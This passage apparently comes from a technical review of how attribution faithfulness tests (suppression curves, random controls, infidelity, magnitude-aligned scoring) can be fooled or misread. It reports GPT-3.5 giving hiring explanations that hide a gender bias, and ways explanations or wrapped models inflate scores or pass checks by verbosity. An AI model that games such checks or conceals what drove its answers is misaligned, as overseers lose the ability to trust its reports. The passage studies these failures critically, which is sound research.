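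Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the fragments alone, and these reached 92.5% accuracy on fragments from the test set. They conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the search chose pixels to support the label the original network predicted from the whole picture. The positions of the pixels can therefore encode the label, as in the earlier experiments where a network identified the class from the mask alone. A better control would be to train networks on the positions without the colours and measure their accuracy.

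The most informative test would put the fragment in a natural context. A tester could copy the kept pixels into photographs of other objects, or replace them in the original photograph with realistic content. If the model relies on those pixels, its answer should change in both cases. The same test is easy to do in text, by asking another question about the same passage that contains "did" but has a different answer. If the model gets both questions right, "did" can't be what determines its answer. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) builds a similar idea into the search by judging each subset on the model's expected output over the possible values of the missing inputs, instead of its output for a single blank replacement.

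Feng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by fine-tuning their models to be uncertain about reduced texts. After fine-tuning, the average reduced reading-comprehension question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and the Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did". The model's score on full questions rose slightly, from 77.4 to 78.0. It evidently didn't need to be confident about fragments to answer ordinary questions, which suggests that "did" was never a good explanation of how it answered them.

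For images, the signs of a real defect are stronger. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified pictures had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them. When they randomly dropped 20% of the pixels during training and testing, the subsets grew, and one network's accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures rose from 69% to 75%. The reliance on small patterns therefore seems to have caused some mistakes. It is less clear that each subset contains the right pixels. Two versions of the search found different subsets for CIFAR-10, and for one network, a cluster of pixels along the bottom edge came from the way the search broke ties.

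### Changing the model to suit the explanation

A search changes the explanation until it scores well on a given model. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, keep the explanation method and change the model. They fine-tune a classifier with its usual loss plus two penalties, averaged over values of s up to 30% or 50% of the pixels:

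- insertion penalty = average of −log K(s)
- deletion penalty = average of log D(s) − log f(x)

The penalties push the model to be confident when it receives only the top-ranked pixels and less confident when those pixels are missing. Training requires smooth changes, but a pixel normally switches abruptly from kept to replaced, so Yoshikawa and Iwata blend each pixel with its replacement. The proportions depend on how far the pixel's attribution score is above or below the cut-off for the top s.

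With Grad-CAM explanations on CIFAR-10, insertion and deletion scores both improved for 57.8% of test images, compared with 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The explanations also improved on a metric the training had not targeted, which measures how well the attribution scores of randomly removed regions predict the resulting fall in confidence.

This is reasonable evidence that Grad-CAM describes the new classifier better, but it isn't evidence about the old one. A developer who deploys the new classifier may be satisfied with that. But the deletion penalty also trains the model to lose confidence when the highlighted pixels are missing, even if the rest of the picture still shows what the object is. In that respect, the method resembles the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues used to inflate scores, although here the same network also makes the predictions in normal use.

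### Removing what the explanation left out

A language model's explanation of its answer can omit something that influenced the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of trials, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the candidate now described as a woman in 70%. None of its explanations gave gender as a reason.

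One response is to search for a better explanation. *FaithLM* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly revises the explanation and the prompt to raise a measured faithfulness score. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) instead change the answer, using a four-step method.

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as each candidate's age, gender and skills.
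2. The original model answers the question and explains its answer.
3. The second model deletes every concept that the explanation did not use as a reason.
4. The original model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user receives this answer with its new explanation.

Luo and colleagues use a suppression test to produce answers. They remove the concepts that the explanation doesn't cite and keep the resulting answer, so an uncited concept such as gender can no longer affect the final answer directly.

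They first tried the method on multiple-choice questions that included a hint about which answer the user liked. The share of hint-influenced answers whose explanations mention the hint rose from 0.225 to 1 for a Qwen model and from 0.120 to 1 for a Gemma model. Luo and colleagues point out that the method guarantees a perfect score on this metric. If the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the method deletes the hint, so the new answer isn't influenced by it and the case is no longer counted.

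Two other metrics are more informative. Matton and colleagues' metric correlates each concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanations mention it. This correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. Some of the increase also follows from the design, because a deleted hint has no effect and gets no mentions. Luo and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps another model predict answers to related questions. Before the change, explanations made these predictions worse, with scores of −0.08 and −0.19. Afterwards the scores were 0.21 and 0.13, but both 95% intervals extended down to zero.

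The gains were smaller on 100 questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma, from 0.73 to 0.80 for a larger Qwen model and from 0.780 to 0.786 for a smaller one, but the intervals overlapped in every case. The smaller Qwen model cited different concepts each time it answered the same question, so the method removed different concepts on each run.

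The guarantee also holds only if the new explanation cites the same concepts as the old one. If it cites fewer, some uncited concepts are still in the shortened question and may influence the answer. If an explanation cites everything, the procedure removes nothing, so a model can get through it unchanged by being verbose, much as Fake-CAM passes by keeping almost the whole picture.

A deleted concept can also influence the answer by affecting which concepts are kept. Luo and colleagues object that in earlier methods a hidden concept can affect how the model breaks a question into parts, but the same objection applies to their own method. In the nursing example, the candidates were 54 and 26, and GPT-3.5 cited age in 72% of its explanations when the woman was older and in 62% when she was younger. If the model treats age as a sign of experience, the method would keep age more often when it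 helps the woman, even though the shortened question never mentions gender. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a tester could check for this influence by swapping the genders in the original question and comparing which concepts the method keeps.

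## How can a good attribution be told from a lucky one?

An attribution can pass a suppression test by luck, even if nobody designed it to score well, because it may happen to keep an influential word. This is more likely when the input is redundant, since any of several words may be enough to support the output. Some artefacts of the test also help every selection, for example when a classifier gives a blank text the same answer as the full one.

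The standard safeguard is a random control. The tester keeps the same number of inputs as the attribution did, but chooses them at random, and runs the same test. The average score over random selections shows what chance achieves, but to judge one attribution, the tester also needs to know how much those scores vary.

### How often does a random selection pass?

Suppose a review has 20 words, and four of them are words of praise, each enough on its own to produce the classifier's prediction. A tester keeps four words at random. The selection fails only if all four come from the other 16 words, which happens in 1,820 of the 4,845 possible selections. A random selection therefore passes with a probability of about 62%.

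Redundancy accounts for most of this. If only one word were enough for the prediction, a random selection of four words would pass 20% of the time.

| Words kept at random, out of 20 | Chance of passing if one word is enough | Chance of passing if any of four words is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% |
| 4 | 20% | 62% |
| 8 | 40% | 90% |

A pass on one such review is therefore weak evidence for an attribution, but passes on several are much stronger evidence. Random selections of four words would pass on ten similar reviews in a row less than 1% of the time. Each pass is also more informative when fewer words are kept.

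A selection can pass with only some of the four praise words, and about three quarters of the random selections that pass contain just one. A deletion test is much stricter here, because the prediction changes only if all four are deleted, and only one of the 4,845 possible four-word selections contains them all.

Backups cause the same problem in deletion tests of the reasoning that language models write before they answer. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), if a model has k independent lines of reasoning, each enough to reach the answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so the step can look unused even though the model used it.

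### Comparing a selection with 50 random ones

Intervention-Consistent Explanation (ICE), an evaluation framework from March 2026, turns the random control into a statistical test.

1. Keep the words that the attribution ranks highest, for example the top 20%, and measure the normalised score retention, which is the share of the model's original score that survives.
2. Draw 50 random sets of the same number of words and measure their retention in the same way.
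3. Compute the win rate, the share of random sets that the selection beats. Chance gives 50% on average.
4. Compute the effect size, which is the selection's lead over the average random set, measured in standard deviations of the random sets. A negative value means that the selection did worse than the average random set.
5. Compute the p-value, the probability that a random selection would rank at least this high. It equals (1 + the number of random sets that do at least as well) / 51.

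Suppose a selection beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. The other four did at least as well, so the selection ranks fifth out of 51. A selection made at random would be equally likely to finish in any of the 51 places, so its chance of finishing fifth or better, the p-value, is 5/51, or about 0.10. To get below the common cut-off of 0.05, the selection would have to beat at least 49 of the 50.

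For a single text, the win rate and the p-value contain almost the same information. The effect size adds information but is easy to misread. If random sets retain 98% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a selection that retains 100% has an effect size of 2. ICE treats any effect size above 0.8 as large, but this selection beats the random average by only two percentage points.

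The test also can't show that a correct attribution is better than chance when the input is very redundant. In the 20-word review, an attribution that keeps exactly the four words of praise passes, but so do about 31 of the 50 random sets. If only passing counts, the p-value is about 0.63. Real scores are graded, so the correct selection might still score higher than the random sets, but only if the model becomes more confident when it receives all four words.

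If the test were run on random selections from 500 texts, about ten would beat all 50 of their controls by luck. ICE therefore applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 10%. But with 50 controls per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51. At that limit, a batch of 500 texts has either no significant results or at least 99, so a few excellent selections can't count as significant on their own. More controls would solve this, but using 50 already takes about 50 times as much computation as a single measurement.

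Zhao and Aletras also compared real attributions with random ones, but to judge the metrics. ICE uses the comparison to judge the attributions.

### Which attributions beat chance?

The ICE experiments covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: judging the sentiment of short film-review sentences (SST-2) and of full reviews (IMDB), comparing pairs of sentences (e-SNLI), and sorting news by topic (AG News). Using two attribution methods, attention and gradients, with each model and task gave 56 combinations. When the test deleted the unselected words, 18 of the 56 did worse than chance, with an average win rate below 50%.

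Attention accounts for only four of the 18, so gradients did worse than chance in half of their 28 combinations. For a sentence in the film-review data containing the phrase "gorgeous, witty, seductive", gradients for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 ranked the word "a" highest and ignored the adjectives, and the selection lost to every random set. However, some of the 18 results are too close to chance (50%) to mean much, such as the 49.4% win rate of attention for DeepSeek on AG News.

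The choice of replacement still matters when a test uses random controls. The next table shows attention's average win rate when the test keeps 20% of the words and either deletes the rest or replaces them with text from other examples.

| Model and task | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Mistral, AG News | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
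| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention looks excellent with one method and worse than random with the other. Replacement is not always the stricter test, since it raised the win rate for Llama 3.1 on long reviews by 23 points. In 5 of the 28 comparisons for attention, switching methods moved the result across ICE's threshold for positive evidence. The Qwen result on e-SNLI is the most convincing in the table because it barely changes between methods.

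Replacement has its own artefacts. Text from other examples can contain words that hint at a label. ICE uses a blacklist to keep them out, but the blacklist had no topic words for AG News. Of 490 altered texts checked, 3.7% contained some contamination, and their win rate differed from that of the clean texts by three points, which was not statistically significant. More seriously, the borrowed words may not fit the sentence, so the model may still be reacting to unnatural text.

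The better method can also depend on the prompt and the keep budget. For GPT-2 on SST-2, attention beat gradients by 10.7 points with the standard prompt but lost by 11.8 with a shorter one. GPT-2 got only 52% of the answers right with the standard prompt, little better than guessing between two labels, so there may have been no stable reasoning to explain. On German text, as the keep budget grew from 10% to 50% of the words, attention's win rate for GPT-2 rose from 47.2% to 66.6%, while that of gradients fell from 54.5% to 42.0%. This happened even though the random sets were always the same size as the selection.

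### Lucky Tokens

In its comparison of deletion and replacement, ICE gives the label "Lucky Tokens" to attributions that narrowly beat chance. The four results with this label have win rates between 51.7% and 59.6%. Results labeled "Truly Faithful" have win rates of at least 60.6%, and the two results below 50% are labeled "Random Guess".

An extension of ICE to written reasoning uses two tests. One gives the model only its reasoning and checks whether it can recover the answer. The other corrupts the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. "Lucky Tokens" here seems to mean reasoning that is enough to recover the answer but that the model doesn't need. On classification tasks, 44% of results fell into this category and 43% into "Random Guess". On grade-school mathematics problems, by contrast, corrupting the reasoning often changed the answer, but the model often couldn't recover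 the answer from the reasoning alone.

The name is misleading in this second sense. When an explanation points to one word of praise in the 20-word review, that word is enough for the prediction, but the prediction stays the same without it because three other words of praise remain. The classifier may well have used that word. As in the earlier "or" model, a correct explanation can produce the same pattern as a lucky one.

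As with the reading-comprehension questions, running the model on a blank text helps to tell a good attribution from a lucky one. If the answer changes, the selected words can support the original answer. The model also gives that answer without them, which suggests that the rest of the text contains backups. The tester can then remove the suspected backups and check whether the selected words become necessary.

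Redundancy also depends on how finely the tester divides the text. On 50 of the mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 0.13 for necessity when the test removed individual tokens and 0.80 when it removed whole sentences. This is probably because a sentence with a few tokens missing is still readable, so the remaining tokens can make up for the missing ones.

### When the control isn't a fair comparison

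A random control removes the effect of an artefact only if the artefact affects the random sets and the selection equally. This condition probably fails in one case in ICE. For GPT-2 on 100 SST-2 sentences, attention had a win rate of 59.8% when the test deleted the unselected words, but 12.9% when it replaced each with an "unknown" token. If the tokens had harmed every selection equally and hidden all differences between them, the win rate should have been near 50%. Perhaps the words attention selects do unusually badly among unknown tokens. Or the output may have been the same for nearly every selection, in which case the result depends on how the test counts ties.

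The words an attribution selects may also form a complete phrase, while random words are usually scattered. A tester could reduce this difference by moving the whole pattern of selected positions, gaps included, to a random place in the text and using the words there as the control.

Random controls for a model's internal components also need to match more than the number of components. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested the language model Gemma-2-2B on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used a tool to break the model's internal activity into features, then grouped the features by concept and labelled each group, for example "Texas". They tried to change the answer from one entity to another by reversing the features for the first and amplifying those for the second. Their random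 controls used the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside the labelled groups.

| Questions about | Original answer disappears: labelled groups | Original answer disappears: random groups | New answer appears: labelled groups | New answer appears: random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
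| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

In three of the four domains, random groups removed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did. For US states, labelled groups removed it 92.8% of the time and random groups 83.4%, so most of the labelled groups' effect could come from general disruption. Without the random comparison, someone who measured only whether the answer disappeared, as a deletion test does, could have presented the 92.8% as strong support for the labels. Each run also amplified features 20-fold, so the disruption was probably greater than in an ordinary deletion test.

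Producing a specific new answer by accident is much harder than suppressing the original one. After Birardi and Paulo tuned the strength of the intervention and chose the best combination of groups for each pair, the labelled groups succeeded in 72.8% of cases for US states, compared with 0.7% for random groups. There were seven combinations of labelled groups to choose from and only three random draws, but that difference can't explain such a large gap.

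The number of attempts did matter for another of Birardi and Paulo's controls, which amplified the most influential features regardless of their labels. They tested it on 49 states, always with Austin as the new answer. The labelled groups succeeded for 82% of the states. An early version of the control, which used the 200 most influential features, also succeeded for 82%, but it used the labels to try different subsets of features. When they removed this advantage, the success rate fell to 2%, so the early result did not show that the labels were unnecessary.

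How hard a control is to beat also depends on the pool it is drawn from. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tests whether a model's answer can be recovered from only the features it uses both when answering directly and when reasoning in writing. The controls are random features from the larger set linked to the direct answer, so they are already likely to be relevant. They recovered 0.45 of the answer on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the shared features recovered 0.60 more. Without the control, a recovery of 0.45 might have seemed like a partial success.

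### What does beating chance establish?

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of seven language models by their contribution to each of seven tasks, including three sets of legal questions. When they set the top 0.5% to zero, accuracy fell to nearly zero in most cases. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero did far less damage.

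Removing random neurons moved the score by more than 10 points in 20 of the 49 combinations of model and task, although Onami and colleagues describe performance under this control as almost identical to the baseline. On LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 14.2% to 43.6% and lowered Gemma-3-12b's from 39.8% to 7.4%. Some baselines were also suspiciously low. Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.76% on PIQA, where guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the scores may partly reflect whether the models gave their answers in the expected format. Onami and colleagues report one score for each control, so readers can't tell how much the result depends on which random neurons they drew.

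The collapse in accuracy is too large to be explained by these problems, but it doesn't show that the neurons are specific to a task. In the two Qwen3 models, removing the neurons chosen for one task brought performance on nearly all the others close to zero. Random neurons are a weak control, because removing any neurons the model needs to produce sensible text will do more damage than removing most others. A stricter control for a claim about legal neurons is a set of neurons chosen for mathematics or medicine, which Onami and colleagues' tests across tasks effectively provide.

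An attribution can beat chance without including everything the model used. In the 20-word review, an attribution that always includes exactly one of the four words of praise would pass every time. Over many reviews, it would easily beat random selections while leaving out three quarters of the evidence.

### Equal scores for different explanations

Several attributions can also pass the same test equally well while explaining the model differently. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied neural networks that plan delivery routes one customer at a time, using inputs such as each customer's location, demand and possible delivery times. Afifi explained the networks' choices with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on the real input with its activity on a reference input. The deletion test altered the customer with the highest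 attribution score and checked whether the network chose a different next stop.

Averaged over six networks that choose stops on a delivery route, the rates at which suppression changed the choice were within 0.02 of each other for gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. But the three methods assigned importance to different kinds of information. For the networks with a standard attention-based design, gradients gave about 60% of the importance to vehicle capacity and customer demand. Integrated gradients gave the largest share, over 40%, to delivery hours, and DeepLIFT put more weight on the current state of the route. A dispatcher who wanted to know why the network had chosen a stop would get a different answer from each method, and the test gives no reason to prefer one.

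Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can give different explanations. A simpler possibility is that the test never compared the parts on which they differ. The test ranks customers by the sum of their inputs' scores, then alters the selected customer as a whole. Two methods that select the same customer therefore get the same result, even if one selects it for its demand and the other for its delivery hours.

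Afifi's control repeats the test on a copy of the network with random weights, instead of choosing customers at random. For the attention-based networks, altering the top customer changed the choice 47% of the time with trained weights and 27% with random ones. For one of the two graph-based designs, the figures were 49% and 12%. This suggests that much of the attention-based networks' score comes from their architecture and not from what they learned, but it doesn't help to choose between the three attribution methods. To compare the methods, a tester could alter one kind of information at a time, such as delivery hours, and check which method best predicts the change.

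## Do scores that use both removal orders or the sizes of attributions do better?

Deletion and insertion tests each catch some omissions that the other misses, so combining the results from both removal orders in one score exposes several of the worthless explanations described so far. A score can also use the sizes of the attributions, which neither curve takes into account. This tests more of the information in an attribution, but it also creates new ways to raise the score.

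### Subtracting one curve from the other

The usual two-sided score is the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC, so higher is better. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, proposed it because a good heatmap should do well on both metrics. Other papers call it the area between the curves for lowest-first and highest-first removal, and Blücher and colleagues call it the symmetric relevance gain. The three scores are equal if both curves use the same replacement value.

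A random ranking then gets zero on average, because insertion and deletion AUCs have the same average over random rankings, as shown earlier. A single random ranking can still score well above or below zero.

Zero is no longer a reference point if the insertion and deletion curves use different replacements. Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024), subtract a deletion AUC with a black replacement from an insertion AUC with a blurred one. That way, the albatross heatmap that Hama and colleagues tested would score 0.740 − 0.270 = 0.47, which looks good, but the same heatmap reversed would score higher, at 0.78. With the same replacement for both curves, the original heatmap scores −0.07 with black and −0.24 with a blur.

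The two-sided score also breaks the ties in the earlier four-input example, where only inputs 1 and 2 matter. Ranking A is 1, 2, 3, 4 and ranking B is 1, 3, 4, 2.

| Model | Ranking | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 1 or 2 | B | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | A | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | B | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

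The difference separates the rankings on both models. However, B scores 0, no better than chance, even though it puts one of the two relevant inputs first. Someone who reads only the top input would learn as much from B as from A. A ranking that puts both relevant inputs in the middle also scores 0, although its top input is irrelevant.

This is because the score weights each position in the ranking, from 0.75 at the top through 0.25 and −0.25 to −0.75 at the bottom. If inputs interact only in pairs, the difference equals the sum of the inputs' Shapley values multiplied by these weights. Inputs 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models, so their contributions cancel under ranking B. On such models, ranking by Shapley value therefore gives the best possible two-sided score, which isn't true of insertion alone. With interactions among three or more inputs, this no longer holds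 exactly.

Some earlier results look more sensible after the subtraction. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM, the nearly constant map, beat three of five real methods on insertion, but all five beat it on the difference. Fake-CAM's difference is 2.8 points, compared with 3.4 for XGrad-CAM, 8.4 for Grad-CAM and 37.5 for Score-CAM. The blob in the middle of the picture also did well on insertion, but its difference is only 0.08, not far from a random map's 0.

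Blücher and colleagues give the best evidence that the score is stable. Across their 40 versions of the removal test, it produced 7 different rankings, which disagreed only about neighbouring or low-ranked methods. For one method, LRP, the variance across the versions was 0.0005 for the two-sided score, compared with 0.0110 for LRP's lead over random in highest-first removal and 0.0128 for its lead in lowest-first removal.

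Stable rankings aren't necessarily correct, and they may not stay stable with other replacements. Hsieh and colleagues used the same kind of score, and their adversarial replacement still changed which method won. A method also scores higher when it uses the same kind of replacement as the test. When Blücher and colleagues filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values scored 0.47 if computed with the same kind of fill and 0.40 if computed with the mean colour. The advantage didn't change the winner here, since LRP, the next best of the standard methods, scored 0.35.

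Walker and colleagues checked whether the score ranks methods consistently from one image to the next. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-101 classifier, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.479 for insertion, 0.378 for deletion and 0.657 for the difference between the two, just above the 0.65 that researchers often require. On remote-sensing images with the same network, none of the three alphas exceeded 0.2.

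The two-sided score is also easy to optimise. Zhou and Shah's beam search maximises it, and Hsia and colleagues' wrapper raises a closely related sum almost to its maximum. Blücher and colleagues give the score's theoretical maximum as 1 for every replacement, but for most models no ranking can reach that. The best possible score is 0.5 for the "or" and "and" models and 0.75 for a model that uses only input 1. Comparisons between models therefore still need a correction like normalised AOPC.

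### Treating the scores as predictions

In the film review "slow start, superb ending", the attribution gave "superb" 0.55, "ending" 0.10, "start" 0.02 and "slow" −0.20. Scores of 0.55, 0.54, 0.53 and 0.52 would rank the words in the same order and so produce identical curves, even though they would imply that all four words matter about equally.

Infidelity and sensitivity-n check the sizes of attributions by treating them as predictions. If a tester removes some inputs, the attributions of those inputs should add up to the fall in the model's output. A catalogue of explanation metrics by DFKI, a German AI research centre, places both in one family, whose members differ in how the tester changes the input and in whether they compare the predicted and actual falls using squared error or correlation.

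Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attribution scores, I is a randomly chosen change that the tester subtracts from the input, and E is the average over many such changes. The product I · φ multiplies the change in each part of the input by that part's score and adds up the results. If a word counts as 1 when present and 0 when missing, I · φ is the sum of the removed words' scores. Lower infidelity is better.

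| Words removed from the film review | Actual fall in output | Predicted fall | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.040 |
| superb, ending | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.017 |
| slow | −0.02 | −0.20 | 0.032 |
| all four | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.005 |

If these four removals are equally likely, the infidelity is about 0.024. The table shows that the attribution understates how much "superb" raises the output and overstates how much "slow" lowers it, errors that a curve cannot show.

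Under the infidelity metric, the best attribution depends on which changes the tester makes to the inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that if each change sets one input to zero, the best score for each input is the effect of removing it alone. If each change is a tiny adjustment to one input, the gradient is best. If the changes remove a particular mixture of larger and smaller sets of inputs, Shapley values are best. Infidelity can also reverse the ranking given by sufficiency or comprehensiveness, as in the example by Shanklin and colleagues.

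Some choices of how to change the input make the test nearly worthless. If the tester always replaces the whole input, infidelity measures only whether the scores add up to f(x) − f(b). For the film review, giving 0.40 to "start" and 0 to every other word would get a perfect result. An attribution that gives every input a score of 0 also does well if the changes rarely affect the output.

Infidelity also depends on the scale of the scores. If an attribution for an additive model is correct except that every score is three times too large, its ranking is perfect, but its infidelity is four times that of an attribution of all zeros. Testers can avoid this by multiplying each attribution by the constant that minimizes its infidelity before comparing methods.

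Anyone who knows how the tester will change the input can calculate the attribution that will do best on the test. Yeh and colleagues give a formula for it, which they also use to design new explanations. The method amounts to linear regression, in which one changes the input many times, records the outputs, and fits the scores that best predict the differences. The result is a fair summary of how the model responds to those changes. But if the changes produce unnatural inputs, the scores may mainly describe how the model reacts to such inputs, and they will still do best on the test.

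Scores can also overfit the test. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 scores, so if a test reuses 1,000 fixed changes, a regression can usually match the effects of all of them exactly and get an infidelity of zero without predicting the effect of any other change. New changes of the same kind would expose the overfitting. The tester would also need a different replacement to find out whether the scores describe more than the model's reaction to one replacement.

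For images, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information. They also measure "sensitivity", which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They point out that a constant explanation gets a perfect sensitivity score, so this measure isn't enough on its own.

### Sensitivity-n

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) say that an attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every subset of n inputs, the scores of those inputs add up to the change in output when they are all set to zero.

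No list of scores can satisfy this property for every set size on the "or" model. Removing either relevant input alone changes nothing, so both scores must be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores must also add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they study satisfy the property at every size only if the model behaves linearly.

They therefore measure how close each method comes. For each size, from one input to about 80% of them, they remove 100 random sets of inputs and calculate the correlation between the summed scores and the actual changes in the model's output. Scores from removing inputs one at a time correlate perfectly for single inputs but steadily less well for larger sets. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT better capture the combined effects of many inputs. For one shallow network trained on IMDB reviews, all the methods had nearly perfect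 correlations at almost every size, because the network was close to additive. A low correlation may therefore reflect interactions in the model that no single list of scores could capture.

Correlation does not depend on scale, which solves the problem of scores that are three times too large. But it also does not change when the same amount is added to every score, because every set in a given comparison has the same number of inputs and all the sums rise equally. Adding 1 to the film-review scores would make them 1.55, 1.10, 1.02 and 0.80, and "slow" would appear to support the positive verdict strongly. A regression fitted to random removals would also do well here, for the same reason as with infidelity.

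### Matching credit to the insertion curve

Walker and colleagues designed magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS) to detect this kind of addition. It extends the insertion and deletion tests as follows.

1. Insert the inputs with the largest absolute scores first and record the model's probability at each step, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without falling.
2. At each step, calculate what share of the total absolute attribution the inserted inputs account for.
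3. Take the gap between the probability and this share as a penalty.
4. Subtract the penalty from the probability, limit the result to between 0 and 1, and calculate the area under the new curve.

The deletion version adds the penalty because lower deletion scores are better. In one of their examples, two heatmaps of a warplane had ordinary insertion AUCs of 0.992 and 0.975. The first heatmap spread small scores over much of the background and received a penalty of 0.183, compared with 0.067 for the second. After subtracting the penalties, the second heatmap scored higher, at 0.908 compared with 0.809.

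MAS is based on the assumption that an input's share of the credit should match the share of the output it restores when inputs are added in ranked order. This is a problem when inputs are redundant. In the "or" model, whichever relevant input is added first restores the whole output, so under MAS it should get all the credit.

| Attribution for the "or" model | MAS insertion (higher is better) | MAS deletion (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
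|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for inputs 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Nearly all credit for input 1, with input 2 ranked second | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Nearly all credit for input 1, with input 2 ranked last | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |

The attribution in the top row is the fairest account of the model, which treats the two inputs identically, but it has the worst insertion score. The difference penalises ranking input 2 last, but an attribution still scores better by giving it almost no credit. Someone could exploit this by running the insertion test on a ranking and setting each input's score to the rise it produced. If no step produces a larger rise than the one before, the penalty disappears and the attribution gets its full insertion AUC.

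MAS ranked methods slightly more consistently. On the ImageNet photographs, its difference had an alpha of 0.715, compared with 0.657 for the ordinary difference. However, Walker and colleagues chose three attribution methods that clearly differed in noise, which the penalty targets. A score that measured only how concentrated a heatmap is might have ranked them just as consistently.

### Evidence against the output

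MAS uses absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish inputs that support the output from inputs that oppose it. Signed rankings do, but they put opposing inputs next to inputs that do almost nothing, as with "slow" and "start" in the film review. If a suppression test removes both words together, the tester can't tell which word had which effect.

A clearer test would remove inputs with negative scores separately from inputs with scores near zero. Removing the first group should raise the output, and removing the second should leave it about the same. The measure of change also has to suit the ranking. A tester who penalises rises in the output as well as falls, as Srinivas and Fleuret did, should rank inputs by the absolute value of their scores. Otherwise, the test penalises an attribution for correctly giving "slow" a negative score.

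Trained networks do contain such evidence. Ancona and colleagues found that removing the pixels with the most negative scores from an image of a handwritten digit increased the network's output for that digit. But on a large image classifier, gradient-based methods often gave scores the wrong sign. This may explain why taking absolute values raised the two-sided score of gradient × input from 0.05 to 0.19 in the comparison by Blücher and colleagues.

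Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, test the sign directly. They take the input with the largest absolute score, w, remove it and calculate the fall in the model's confidence:

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without that input)

If w and ΔC have opposite signs, the explanation violates what they call polarity consistency. For example, suppose an attention-based explanation gives "slow" the largest weight. The positive weight suggests that the word supports the verdict, but ΔC is −0.02, so this is a violation. The method's score is its share of violations across the dataset, and lower is better.

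With a keep budget of one, comprehensiveness equals ΔC, so it also turns negative in this example. But averaging over larger selections can hide the error. Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets and found that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a rank correlation using absolute values did not reflect the level of violations. Methods that produce only positive scores, such as raw attention weights, did worst. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which supplies a sign, reduced the violations considerably.

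The polarity test examines only one input and ignores the size of the effect, so a fall of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 0.5. An attribution can pass automatically if it scores each input by the change from removing it, using the same replacement as the test. A very confident model also makes the test easy, because removing an input can hardly raise the model's confidence. Random positive scores would then produce few violations, so the test needs them as a control.

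### Results on language models

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (December 2025), which shares two authors with the paper that introduced MAS, reports both deletion AUC and MAS. Its method, CAGE, builds a graph of how each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on earlier generated sentences, then traces credit back to the prompt. The paper compares attribution methods used with CAGE to the same methods when they count only the prompt's direct influence. These are three of the results for Llama 3 8B on MorehopQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. Lower scores are better.

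| Attribution method | Deletion AUC, direct | Deletion AUC, graph | MAS deletion, direct | MAS deletion, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
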